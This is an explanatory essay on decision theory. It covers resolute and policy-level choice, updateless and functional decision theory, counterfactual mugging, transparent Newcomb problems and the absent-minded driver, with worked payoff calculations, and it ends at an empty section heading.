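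He thinks that when the time comes to carry out a plan, the agent should compare how life will go if it honours its assurance with how life would have gone if it had given none. If honouring the assurance leaves the agent at least as well off, the agent should honour it. Otherwise, giving the assurance was foolish and the agent is free to break it. The traveller should pay, since paying $1,000 after a lift is far better than never having had the lift. A buyer who offers $100 for something worth $100 to them, and then learns that the seller would have taken $50, must also pay the $100, because sellers wouldn't deal with people who back out of any offer they later find excessive.

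This test depends on how things turned out, so it can reject a plan that was best in advance. In Gauthier's example, a farmer wants a neighbour's help with the harvest and would have to help in return. Mutual help leaves the farmer with 8 if luck is good, which has a probability of 0.8, and with 0 if it is bad. Without help, the farmer gets 5. An unconditional assurance to reciprocate has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the farmer would like to give it. But after bad luck, honouring it would leave the farmer worse off than never having given it, so under this test the farmer need not honour it. The neighbour gets 10 if the farmer reciprocates, 0 if not, and 9 by refusing to help. An assurance that holds only in good luck is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who refuses. The farmer then gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4, and the neighbour gets 9 instead of 10.

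Carrying out a threat is harder to justify, because doing so normally leaves the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat. In the territorial dispute, for example, the first country would rather back down than go to war. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out such threats if making them had offered the best expected outcome. He gave up this view because an agent whose threat has failed has learned that its course of action has gone badly.

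Gauthier lets the agent apply the test to a policy instead of a single assurance, which makes it rational to carry out some plans that would fail the test individually. If the farmer expects ten such harvests, a policy of unconditional assurances is worth 64, against 50 without it. Even if the first harvest goes badly, the other nine are worth 57.6, so the farmer still does better by keeping the policy. A firm can retaliate against price cuts for the same reason. But no series of ordinary gains could outweigh the loss from carrying out an "apocalyptic" threat that failed, so Gauthier concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely make one. His theory therefore doesn't go as far as policy-level choice, which would have the agent carry out any threat included in the best policy under the prior.

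In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) goes further, partly for reasons that don't involve predictors. In one case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, over two minutes. A piece is worth its size, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more makes her slightly better off, so if she decides piece by piece, she accepts them all and ends 9 below where she started. A plan to take the first hundred pieces and then stop would have secured nearly the whole apple.

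Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne replied to such cases that Eve's theory isn't at fault and that she merely lacks the ability to bind herself. Meacham says this ability could be either an extra option that takes Eve straight to the result of a plan or the willpower to carry a plan through. Extra options would help her, but willpower wouldn't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, because the agent would have to violate the theory to stop eating. Meacham rejects their defence and proposes cohesive decision theory, on which the agent should find the plan with the highest expected utility under its initial probabilities and do what that plan requires now.

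### Plans that are stable but open to revision

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman starts from the limits of ordinary people. He describes how they settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in later, so that they can coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Someone who reopened every decision whenever it came to mind would waste time and be useless as a partner. People therefore need habits of leaving most plans alone, and one can judge these habits by their results.

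This argument supports not reopening the question, but it is much weaker once someone has reopened it, because the usefulness of a habit of keeping plans doesn't by itself show that keeping this plan is best now. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman restricts his view to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which means obeying a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

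Bratman offers a test of regret for people who do reconsider. Suppose someone resolves to stop after one glass of wine but, at dinner, comes to prefer a second. If they expect to be glad afterwards that they stopped, and to regret it if they didn't, they have reason to keep the resolution even though they now prefer the second glass. The plan to drink the toxin fails this test because, by the evening, a person who drank it would regret the illness and would have had the million either way. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman rejects sophisticated choice because it can't account for sticking to a resolution against one's current preference, and he rejects resolute choice because it leaves people too little room to change their minds.

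By the same reasoning, Parfit's traveller would regret paying once safely home, so Bratman's position does not help a traveller stranded in the desert. It handles temptation better, and it also suggests how to treat unforeseen situations. A habit of not reconsidering is useful in circumstances like those in which people formed it, and a new kind of circumstance is a good reason to think again. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, explains the stability of intentions by people's trust in their earlier selves. That trust should weaken when the earlier self did not foresee the situation.

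Gauthier likewise allows people to change their minds when the situation differs significantly from what they reasonably expected. Neither allowance excuses a traveller who reaches town and says that circumstances have changed, because arriving safely with the reward still to pay is exactly what the traveller planned for. The traveller could make an exception for a surprise, such as finding that their house has burned down, without making the ride a bad deal for the driver. If the detour costs the driver $100 and the reward is $1,000, the driver gains on average as long as the chance of payment is above 10%. The plan can therefore contain wide exceptions, provided that they don't cover the case in which everything goes as expected.

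### The case against

According to the philosopher Brian Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality, what is rational for an agent at a given moment depends on its perspective at that moment, so a plan has no authority of its own. The agent's earlier self matters only as another agent with whom it may need to coordinate. DiGiovanni uses the theory to criticise resolute and updateless reasoning. The traveller in the desert and the traveller in town both want to survive, but have different evidence and make different decisions. If their separate choices lead to a result that is worse for both, neither chose the combination, and neither was necessarily irrational.

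DiGiovanni's central argument is that an intention is not a commitment. If the earlier self can bind the later self, time-slice rationality recommends doing so. But if the earlier self only intends that the later self will pay, the later self can still refuse. The intention doesn't oblige the later self to pay, just as one person's endorsement of a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. Replying that the later self will pay because paying is rational assumes that paying is rational, which is what the earlier self needs to show.

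The defaults on John's fixed-deposit accounts are some evidence of a gap between intention and commitment, but those savers also faced temptation, so the defaults don't isolate the traveller's problem. An agent that overestimates how firmly it will keep to its intentions may accept a policy's drawbacks without ever getting its benefits.

People carry out many everyday intentions because something in the later situation gives them a reason to. DiGiovanni mentions the person who has worked up the will to go to the gym and would now find it harder to turn back, and the friend whose conscience makes telling a secret unpleasant. In both cases, keeping to the plan is also the better act when the time comes. Most real travellers would probably pay for a similar reason, because they felt gratitude or shame, but Parfit's traveller feels neither.

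### Replies and what they establish

Joe Carlsmith's reply resembles Gauthier's point about the couch. Carlsmith says that in the desert he would gladly rig up a device to blow off his arm in town if he didn't pay, and he asks why he shouldn't skip the device and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a story in which the traveller's mother, who cares just as much about the traveller's survival, meets the pair in town. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, since her child is already safe.

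As told, this story leaves out the forecast. If the driver had stopped only because he foresaw that the mother would burn the money, the two cases would be much more alike, and a traveller would benefit from having such a mother. That is a reason to want her to have the disposition. It is a reason for her to burn the money only if, as Gauthier holds, the value of a way of deliberating carries over to the acts it selects. Carlsmith's question makes that principle attractive but doesn't prove it. Unlike a bare intention, the device changes what will happen in town if the traveller refuses.

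Another reply is that the traveller in town is really choosing a policy, and that paying is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that it makes the most money only from the perspective of someone who is still uncertain about the lift, and the traveller no longer is. Requiring the traveller to judge from that perspective assumes that policy-level choice is correct. But the time-slice theorist makes a similar assumption, that only the present perspective counts. DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to define success from any perspective but the agent's own at the time. Gauthier would ask why an agent's success should exclude what it has already gained from its way of deliberating.

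Treating one's earlier intentions like a stranger's opinions faces a different and serious objection. Christine Korsgaard argued against Parfit that people have to regard themselves as unified over time because they have to act, and many of their actions take years. Nobody could train as a doctor, for example, if they gave the previous day's plan no more weight than a neighbour's advice. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) develops a related idea, that commitment is partly a task of self-constitution, in which a person makes themselves into one agent.

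It doesn't follow that the traveller should pay. A unified person can still change their mind, and unity doesn't determine which plans they should keep. Planning over time is central to Bratman's account of agency, yet he thinks it irrational to drink the toxin. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, suggests that people who form an intention expect their later selves to be "swept along" by a story they are taking part in. That may explain how people carry out plans without reconsidering them, but a traveller who stops to ask whether to pay is no longer being swept along.

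MacIntosh (2022) tries to close the gap by changing what the agent wants. He argues that Gauthier's theories fail to make assurances or threats rational, and that a theory can do so only if it is rational to revise one's aims when forming the intention. The traveller would have to come to care more about keeping promises than about $1,000. Paying after reaching town would then be the traveller's best act, so even a sophisticated chooser could plan on it, and a time-slice theorist would not object. But it is doubtful that people can change their aims on demand. Kavka remarks that a promise to oneself would win the million for one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, but that the recipient of the offer in his example is not such a person.

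DiGiovanni agrees that it may be reasonable, ex ante, to convince oneself that policy-level choice is rational. The two sides therefore give much the same practical advice when an earlier self foresees the problem and can change its later conduct. They disagree mainly about whether the final act is itself rational or only an acceptable drawback of a worthwhile policy. Their advice differs when no earlier self made a plan. Suppose the driver finds the traveller unconscious, forecasts that this person would pay on waking up in town, and takes them there for that reason. The traveller wakes and learns this, having never given an assurance or formed an intention. Neither Gauthier's test nor resolute choice requires them to pay, because there is no assurance or plan to honour. Under Meacham's theory and its close relative, updateless decision theory, they should still pay, because paying is part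 of the plan that would have been best by their initial probabilities. DiGiovanni regards such cases as the hardest to justify, since no earlier self wanted to bind the one who now has to pay.

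## Updateless decision theory and the choice of a whole policy

The traveller who wakes up in town has already received the lift. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) asks whether an agent should also pay for a benefit it never received. A predictor whom the agent knows to be honest tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement after the coin has landed tails. It will never meet the predictor again, and nothing else depends on whether it pays.

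| Policy for tails | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, however, paying just loses $100, so an agent who follows CDT or EDT refuses.

Like the traveller who wakes up in town, the agent has no earlier plan or assurance to honour. Gauthier's test wouldn't require payment even if the agent had given an assurance, because paying leaves it $100 worse off than if it had given none. Nesov points out that an agent that knew about the offer in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 unless it paid, but this agent had no warning.

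The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the forecast of whether the agent would pay is right with probability q. On heads, an agent that would pay gets the $10,000 with probability q, and an agent that would refuse gets it by mistake with probability 1 − q. The two policies are then worth

Pay: 0.5 × q × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000q − $50

Refuse: 0.5 × (1 − q) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000q.

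Paying is better when $10,000q is more than $5,050, or when q is more than 0.505. For a payment c and a prize B, the threshold is 1/2 + c/(2B). The same expression gives the 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem, where c is $1,000 and B is $1,000,000.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure but no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob, who is good at reasoning about her. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p is zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. So the best policy is to hide even a low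 card, although once she has drawn one, showing it would save her 25 cents.

### Dropping the observation

Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed what became updateless decision theory to get such cases right. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) imagines the agent as the decision program of an AI, which takes all its memories and sensory data as input and outputs a decision. A possible world is a larger program that runs the decision program inside it, perhaps more than once. If the predictor in the counterfactual mugging makes forecasts by running a copy of the agent's program, choosing an output for the input "tails" settles both what the agent does on tails and what the predictor forecasts on heads.

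Three formulas show how the theory differs from EDT. As before, o is the observation and π is the policy. E[U | …] is the expected utility under the prior, given whatever follows the bar.

EDT: do the act a with the highest E[U | o, π(o) = a].

UDT 1.0 (2009): do the act a with the highest E[U | π(o) = a].

UDT 1.1 (2010): find the policy π* with the highest E[U | π], then do π*(o).

After tails, EDT compares −$100 for paying with $0 for refusing. UDT 1.0 still includes both outcomes of the coin toss in its expected value, so it compares $5,000q − $50 for paying with $5,000 − $5,000q for refusing, and recommends paying if q is above 0.505. Its formula uses the observation only to identify which decision the agent is making, not as evidence about which world is actual.

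McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states this more exactly. The expected utility of returning a on input o is

EUₒ(a) = Σ M(o, a, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over every possible history E of all the worlds the agent cares about. M(o, a, E) is the probability that E would be the history if the program returned a on input o. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition", because the program often can't work out for certain what follows from its own output. In UDT 1.1, M depends on a whole policy and a history.

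An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, the agent watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw it states a probability of red, and it scores higher the closer its forecasts are to the truth. Suppose the first ball is red. Half of the possible orders begin with red, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. The orders that begin with white contribute the same score whatever the agent would say after a red first ball, so they don't affect that choice. The best forecast is therefore 4/9, the same as updating would give. As in the umbrella example, the two methods agree because the policy doesn't affect the events being predicted.

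### Two copies that must choose differently

Six months after his first proposal, Dai found a problem that UDT 1.0 can get wrong. Someone copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

To evaluate its options, copy 1 has to judge what its own choice implies about copy 2's. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and both options are worth $10. Either way copy 1 is indifferent, so it needs a tie-breaker, such as choosing the option that comes first alphabetically. Copy 2 runs the same program and breaks its tie the same way,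 so both choose A and get nothing. They would do better by tossing coins, but would then get only $5 each on average.

UDT 1.0 can coordinate the two copies if it has the right beliefs. If copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is sure that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. But whoever supplied those beliefs had already chosen the policy.

An agent using UDT 1.1 sets its number aside at first and scores every policy:

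| If number 1 | If number 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie, but the tie is harmless because both copies carry out the same search and break the tie the same way. They therefore settle on the same complete policy, say A for number 1 and B for number 2. Each copy looks up its own number only after that. As Dai acknowledged, the method relies on the copies having the same program and preferences. Otherwise, copy 1 might settle on the second row of the table and copy 2 on the third, and both would choose A.

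UDT 1.0 can fail even when there is no tie. In an example from LessWrong's entry on the theory, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses $10 or $20, but gets the money only if it would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent treats the two choices as independent and thinks it would choose $10 on the other result with probability r. Choosing $10 is then worth $10 × r and choosing $20 is worth $20 × (1 − r), so it chooses $10 whenever r is above two thirds. The same reasoning would lead it to choose $10 on the other result too, which confirms its belief. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies for heads and tails and chooses $20 on both.

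Choosing a whole policy and declining to update are therefore separate steps, and an agent can take either without the other.

| What the agent chooses | Counterfactual mugging | Two numbered copies |
|---|---|---|
| An act, after updating (EDT) | Refuses | Can fail |
| A policy, after updating | Refuses | Succeeds |
| An act, without updating (UDT 1.0) | Pays | Can fail |
| A policy, without updating (UDT 1.1) | Pays | Succeeds |

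Updating does the copies no harm. Both copies exist whichever one the agent is, so learning its number doesn't rule out any possible world. But in the mugging, an agent that updates on tails before choosing a policy leaves the $10,000 out of its calculation.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A policy can also influence which observation the agent makes, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In the version from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. The prediction is right 99% of the time. The agent sees box B either full or empty and can take one box or two in each case, so there are four policies.

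| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Value with a perfect predictor | Value with a 99% predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take only B | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take only B | Take both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take only B | $0 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |

With the 99% predictor, the second policy is best. An agent who follows it sees $1,000,000 in box B 99% of the time and takes only that. The other 1% of the time, the forecast is wrong, box B is empty, and the agent takes the $1,000. Agents who follow CDT or EDT use the last policy, taking both boxes whatever they see, and get $979,010 less on average.

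The best policy depends on the predictor's exact rule. If the predictor filled box B only for agents who would leave the $1,000 behind whatever they saw, the second policy would be worth just $10,990. The first would still be worth $990,000 and would be the best, although an agent following it would occasionally see that box B was empty and still leave the $1,000 behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that leaving the $1,000 next to a full box has the same structure as paying the driver after reaching town. They suggest that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes may be responding to the moral overtones of the desert story or how vividly each story describes the money. *On Functional Decision Theory* argues instead that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who do so end up poorer.

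The best policy doesn't always require the agent to give up money. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a homeowner hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to the owner asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying.

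Suppose the prior probability of termites is 1% and the forecast is always right. An owner whose policy is to pay loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and $1,000,000 in the remaining case, an average of $10,990. An owner who refuses loses $1,000,000 in one case out of 100, an average of $10,000. Refusing is better by $990 because the policy affects when letters arrive but not which houses have termites.

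### Commitments that nobody had to make

An agent that follows UDT behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make under its prior. When a situation arises, it works out what it would have committed to and does that, so it doesn't have to foresee the situation or bind itself in advance with, say, a contract. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that real precommitment takes foresight and often money, so a theory that advises people to precommit whenever they can is a roundabout way of getting the same behaviour.

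These unmade commitments include threats. In LessWrong's example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Game theorists normally rule out such a threat if carrying it out would cost Alice more than letting the theft go, because they require each player's plan to be best at every point in the game, including the points the plan is meant to prevent. UDT drops that requirement. Suppose a theft costs Alice $10 and retaliating costs her another $30. If Bob steals with probability 0.9 when she lets thefts go and 0.1 when she retaliates, her average loss is $9 under the lenient policy and $4 under the harsh one. Under UDT, she therefore retaliates, even after the threat has failed and retaliating only adds $30 to her loss. If the threat left Bob's probability of stealing above 0.225, the lenient policy would have the lower average loss.

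UDT also supports resisting threats. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can read the program of a wealthy trading AI and has written a computer virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The AI can stop the virus by paying $100 million. The researcher releases it only when confident that the AI will pay. After the release, paying is cheaper than refusing, so CDT recommends paying. But an AI known to refuse will probably not face the demand. If the researcher judges the AI's policy correctly with probability q, a policy of paying costs $100 million × q on average, and a policy of refusing costs $150 million × (1 − q), so refusing is better when q is above 0.6.

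UDT does not make an agent's policy visible to others. If the predictor in the counterfactual mugging can only guess, so that q is 0.5, paying is worth $50 less than refusing, and an updateless agent refuses. By the same reasoning, a government that followed UDT could hold inflation at zero without a binding law, but it would have a reason to do so only if the public could tell what its policy was.

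### Which prior

The instruction to use the prior doesn't specify which probabilities count as the prior. With a perfect predictor, paying on tails is the better policy if the prior gives heads a probability above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent whose prior already included the fact that the coin landed tails would give heads zero probability and refuse to pay. For a program, the natural choice of prior is what its makers believed when they wrote it, but a person has no obvious equivalent.

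The prior also has to cover predictors the agent hasn't met. In the discussion under Nesov's post, readers imagined a second predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* the first. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and will meet the second with probability p. A policy of paying the first predictor is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Under UDT, an agent that thought the two equally likely beforehand should therefore refuse, even after it meets the first predictor and knows that the second isn't there. Readers who defended paying replied that an offer exactly like Nesov's is more probable than the same offer with an opposite predictor hidden behind it. This may be true, but UDT doesn't supply that judgement about the prior.

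A wrong prior can lead to large losses, especially if one coin decides many such offers. *Embedded Agency* calls UDT an elegant solution to a broad class of problems but says it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

### How a policy is linked to predictions of it

The formula for UDT 1.1 contains E[U | π], the expected utility given a policy, but people disagree about how to interpret the bar. To calculate this expected utility, the agent must decide what else would be different if its policy were different. Its own acts would be, and presumably so would an accurate forecast of them. It is less clear whether things that are merely correlated with the policy would be different too.

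One answer is to condition on the policy, as EDT conditions on the act. According to LessWrong, Dai favours an approach like this. The standard objection is the smoking lesion, an imaginary condition that causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Conditioning on a decision to smoke raises the probability of the lesion, so EDT advises against smoking even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. Going updateless doesn't help, because the problem contains no observation to ignore. However, the example is a weak test. Defenders of EDT reply that someone who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the lesion by deciding to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, also think the problem is badly confused and recommend abandoning it.

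A second answer counts only the causal effects of adopting the policy. This removes the lesion problem, but it fails if the prediction is based on something that existed before the choice. Soares and Fallenstein change their blackmail story so that the researcher steals the AI's original program, and the AI can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. Rewriting itself to refuse can't change the stolen copy. An AI that reasons causally therefore concludes that if the virus is coming anyway, a commitment to refuse would only turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. If the AI is certain that the copy would not rewrite itself to refuse, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid doing so itself. The researcher can work this out from the stolen program and releases the virus.

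In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett tries to keep the causal approach by adding the agent's policy to the causal graph, so that predictors and simulations can depend on it. Barnett then has to explain what a policy is and when it begins to exist.

Functional decision theory (FDT), the best-known proposal of this kind, relies on logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two accurate calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but nobody can coherently imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. If both calculators happen to be pink, however, one can easily imagine either being green. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. An agent following FDT asks which output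 of its decision function would lead to the best result, supposing that everything that depends on the output changes with it. It leaves the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem because the forecast depends on its decision function, and it smokes in the lesion problem because the lesion doesn't. In the stolen-program case, it refuses because it reasons that the stolen copy will reach the same conclusion it does.

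In FDT the observation determines which output the agent varies, just as it labels the decision in UDT 1.0. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* accordingly describes FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. Yudkowsky and Soares's printed formula evaluates one act at a time, but they prefer a version that evaluates whole policies, which they say makes a difference in some problems with several agents.

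No one has a satisfactory general account of logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. A decision function's output for a given input is fixed, so asking what would happen if it returned something else is like asking what would follow if 6,288 + 1,048 were 3,159.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that tries to answer such questions by formal proof. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, searches for a proof that some policy would lead to it. In the stolen-program case, it finds a proof that refusing leads to no loss, and selects refusal. But in logic, anything follows from a false assumption. Suppose the program is evaluating a device that always picks "low", where "high" would bring 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. It can prove that the device doesn't pick "medium", so it can also prove that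 *if* the device picks "medium", the outcome is 3. It may then recommend "medium". This error can't arise when the program evaluates its own choice, if its logic is consistent. But the method still needs certainties, so it can't handle chance.

Even where the proofs work, being good at prediction can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein recount a game in which a person and a program each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows that the program can simulate people perfectly, and writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, which is its best reply.

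### The number of policies

With k acts and n possible observations there are kⁿ policies, and n itself grows quickly when observations arrive in sequence. Suppose a program receives ten yes-or-no signals and chooses between two acts after each. It could be in any of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 positions, and a policy must specify an act for each, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, a number with 616 digits. In an ordinary problem, where the world doesn't respond to the policy, the program could work backwards from the last signal and find the best policy with 2,046 comparisons between two acts. If a predictor's response can depend on any combination of the program's choices, there is in general no such shortcut, because changing one entry in the policy can change the value of all the others.

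UDT 1.1 therefore defines the best policy more than it provides a method for finding it. Programs that choose by policy have to narrow the search. The learning agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* can choose only from a limited list of candidate policies, some of which may choose at random between acts. At each step it scores every candidate by its expected reward in the worst environment it considers possible, picks the best one and draws an act from it. After the next observation it revises its beliefs and scores the list again.

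## Whether act-by-act reasoning can reproduce the best policy

Searching every policy takes a lot of computation, so an agent would benefit from being able to find the best one, or at least recognise it, by considering one act at a time. The usual test case is the absent-minded driver, which the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

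A driver is heading home late at night. The first motorway exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). Driving past both exits leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and the driver knows they won't remember passing the first when they reach the second, so they can't plan to do one thing at the first exit and another at the second.

A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Tossing a coin at each exit is better than either. If the driver continues with probability p each time, they get home with probability p(1 − p) and reach the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

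EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps because the same rule applies on two occasions that require different acts.

### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose first that the driver can't randomise and plans always to continue. On reaching an exit, they reason that this plan takes them past both exits, so they are equally likely to be at either. Leaving now would yield 0 or 4, an average of 2, while continuing would yield 1. They would rather leave, although their preferences haven't changed and they already knew they would reach an exit. If they then notice that they would have reasoned the same way at the first exit and left, they must conclude that this is the first exit, so they should continue. But that restores the original plan, and the argument for leaving applies again.

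Randomising does not obviously help. Under the best policy, the driver reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so three fifths of all the exits they see are first exits. Suppose they keep that belief and ask which p would be best from here on. The answer maximises

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3 instead of 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein found that only one policy survives this kind of review, continuing with probability 4/9, and it is worth just 1.19.

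Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. A driver at an exit controls only the present choice. The choice at the other exit belongs to another occasion, so the driver should hold it fixed at what the policy prescribes. Under the policy of 2/3, the two acts are then worth

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

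Neither act is better, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. The earlier calculation was wrong because it changed the driver's rule at both exits but kept beliefs that fit only the old rule. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same correction in their own paper, after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson, but they thought neither way of reasoning was valid in every case.

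Both acts are worth 1.6, although the whole trip is worth only 1.33, because a driver who averages over exits counts a trip twice if it reaches the second exit. Those trips pay 2 on average, while the rest pay 0. *The Forgetful Passenger* shows that such averages can be a sound basis for betting. In its example, the driver continues with probability one half at each exit, and a passenger who forgets earlier exits can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. A single ticket bought before the trip wins a quarter of the time and loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys a ticket at each exit the car reaches gains $5 per trip on average, because they hold two tickets on the trips that win.

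For any policy p, continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of EU(p). The driver would therefore rather continue if p is below 2/3 and exit if p is above 2/3.

The repair has two weaknesses. First, if the driver can't randomise, every policy fails the test. A driver who always continues would rather exit, and one who always exits knows that this is the first exit and would rather continue. Wei Dai points this out in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, and asks why the driver shouldn't just remember the plan or work it out again. Updateless decision theory does this, without needing the probability of being at the first exit. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* raises the second weakness. If the driver's policy is to continue with probability 2/3, every act looks equally good, so the comparison gives no reason to choose that probability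 in particular. The driver needs another way to find the best policy before the test can confirm it.

### Beliefs about where one is

The repair also depends on the figure of three fifths, which expresses a self-locating belief, a belief about where or when one is. Philosophers disagree about how to form such beliefs. In their standard example, Sleeping Beauty, researchers put someone to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first awakening. Thirders say that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, because only one in three awakenings happens after heads. Halvers say one half, because she knew she would wake up either way.

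Thirding makes the probability of each situation proportional to how often the agent can expect to be in it. The version of halving relevant here keeps the probability of each whole history and divides it equally among the occasions within that history. Under the best policy, a halving driver assigns a probability of two thirds to being at the first exit, rather than the three fifths that thirding gives.

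Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that act-by-act reasoning can get wrong. In Sleeping Beauty's terms, someone offers her a bet at every awakening that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A halver who considers only the present bet expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents on average. A thirder expects to lose 30 cents and declines. A halver who follows EDT also declines, because accepting now is evidence that she accepts at the other awakening too.

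An agent has to count the second awakening once, either in the belief or in the consequences of the choice. An agent who combines thirding with EDT counts it twice. In an example from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), choosing Left pays $5 on heads, and choosing Right pays $2 at each awakening on tails. Left is the better policy, with an expected payoff of $2.50 against $2 for Right. But the agent who combines thirding with EDT values Left at 1/3 × $5, or $1.67, and Right at 2/3 × 2 × $2, or $2.67, and so chooses Right.

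The same pattern appears in the driver's problem. For each combination, the table gives the probability of continuing that it supports, with the average payoff per trip in brackets.

| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| CDT: only the present choice changes | 0.67 (1.333) | 0.74 (1.316) |
| EDT: the choice at the other exit changes too | 0.53 (1.275) | 0.67 (1.333) |

Some philosophers defend 0.53. In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) object that the usual repair splits the driver into two agents who choose independently. They argue that seeing an exit is informative because it rules out having already left the motorway, and that only a driver who continues with probability 0.53 is safe from a series of bets that guarantees a loss. A commenter on Dai's post had reached the same number by maximising (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), the average payoff per exit seen. The commenter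 explained that this is the right quantity for bets offered at every exit but the wrong one for choosing a route. The driver gets the payoff once per trip, however many exits they pass. Over 1,000 trips, continuing with probability 0.53 would earn about 1,275, compared with 1,333 for 2/3, which is a strong reason to prefer 2/3.

### Policies that pass the test without being best

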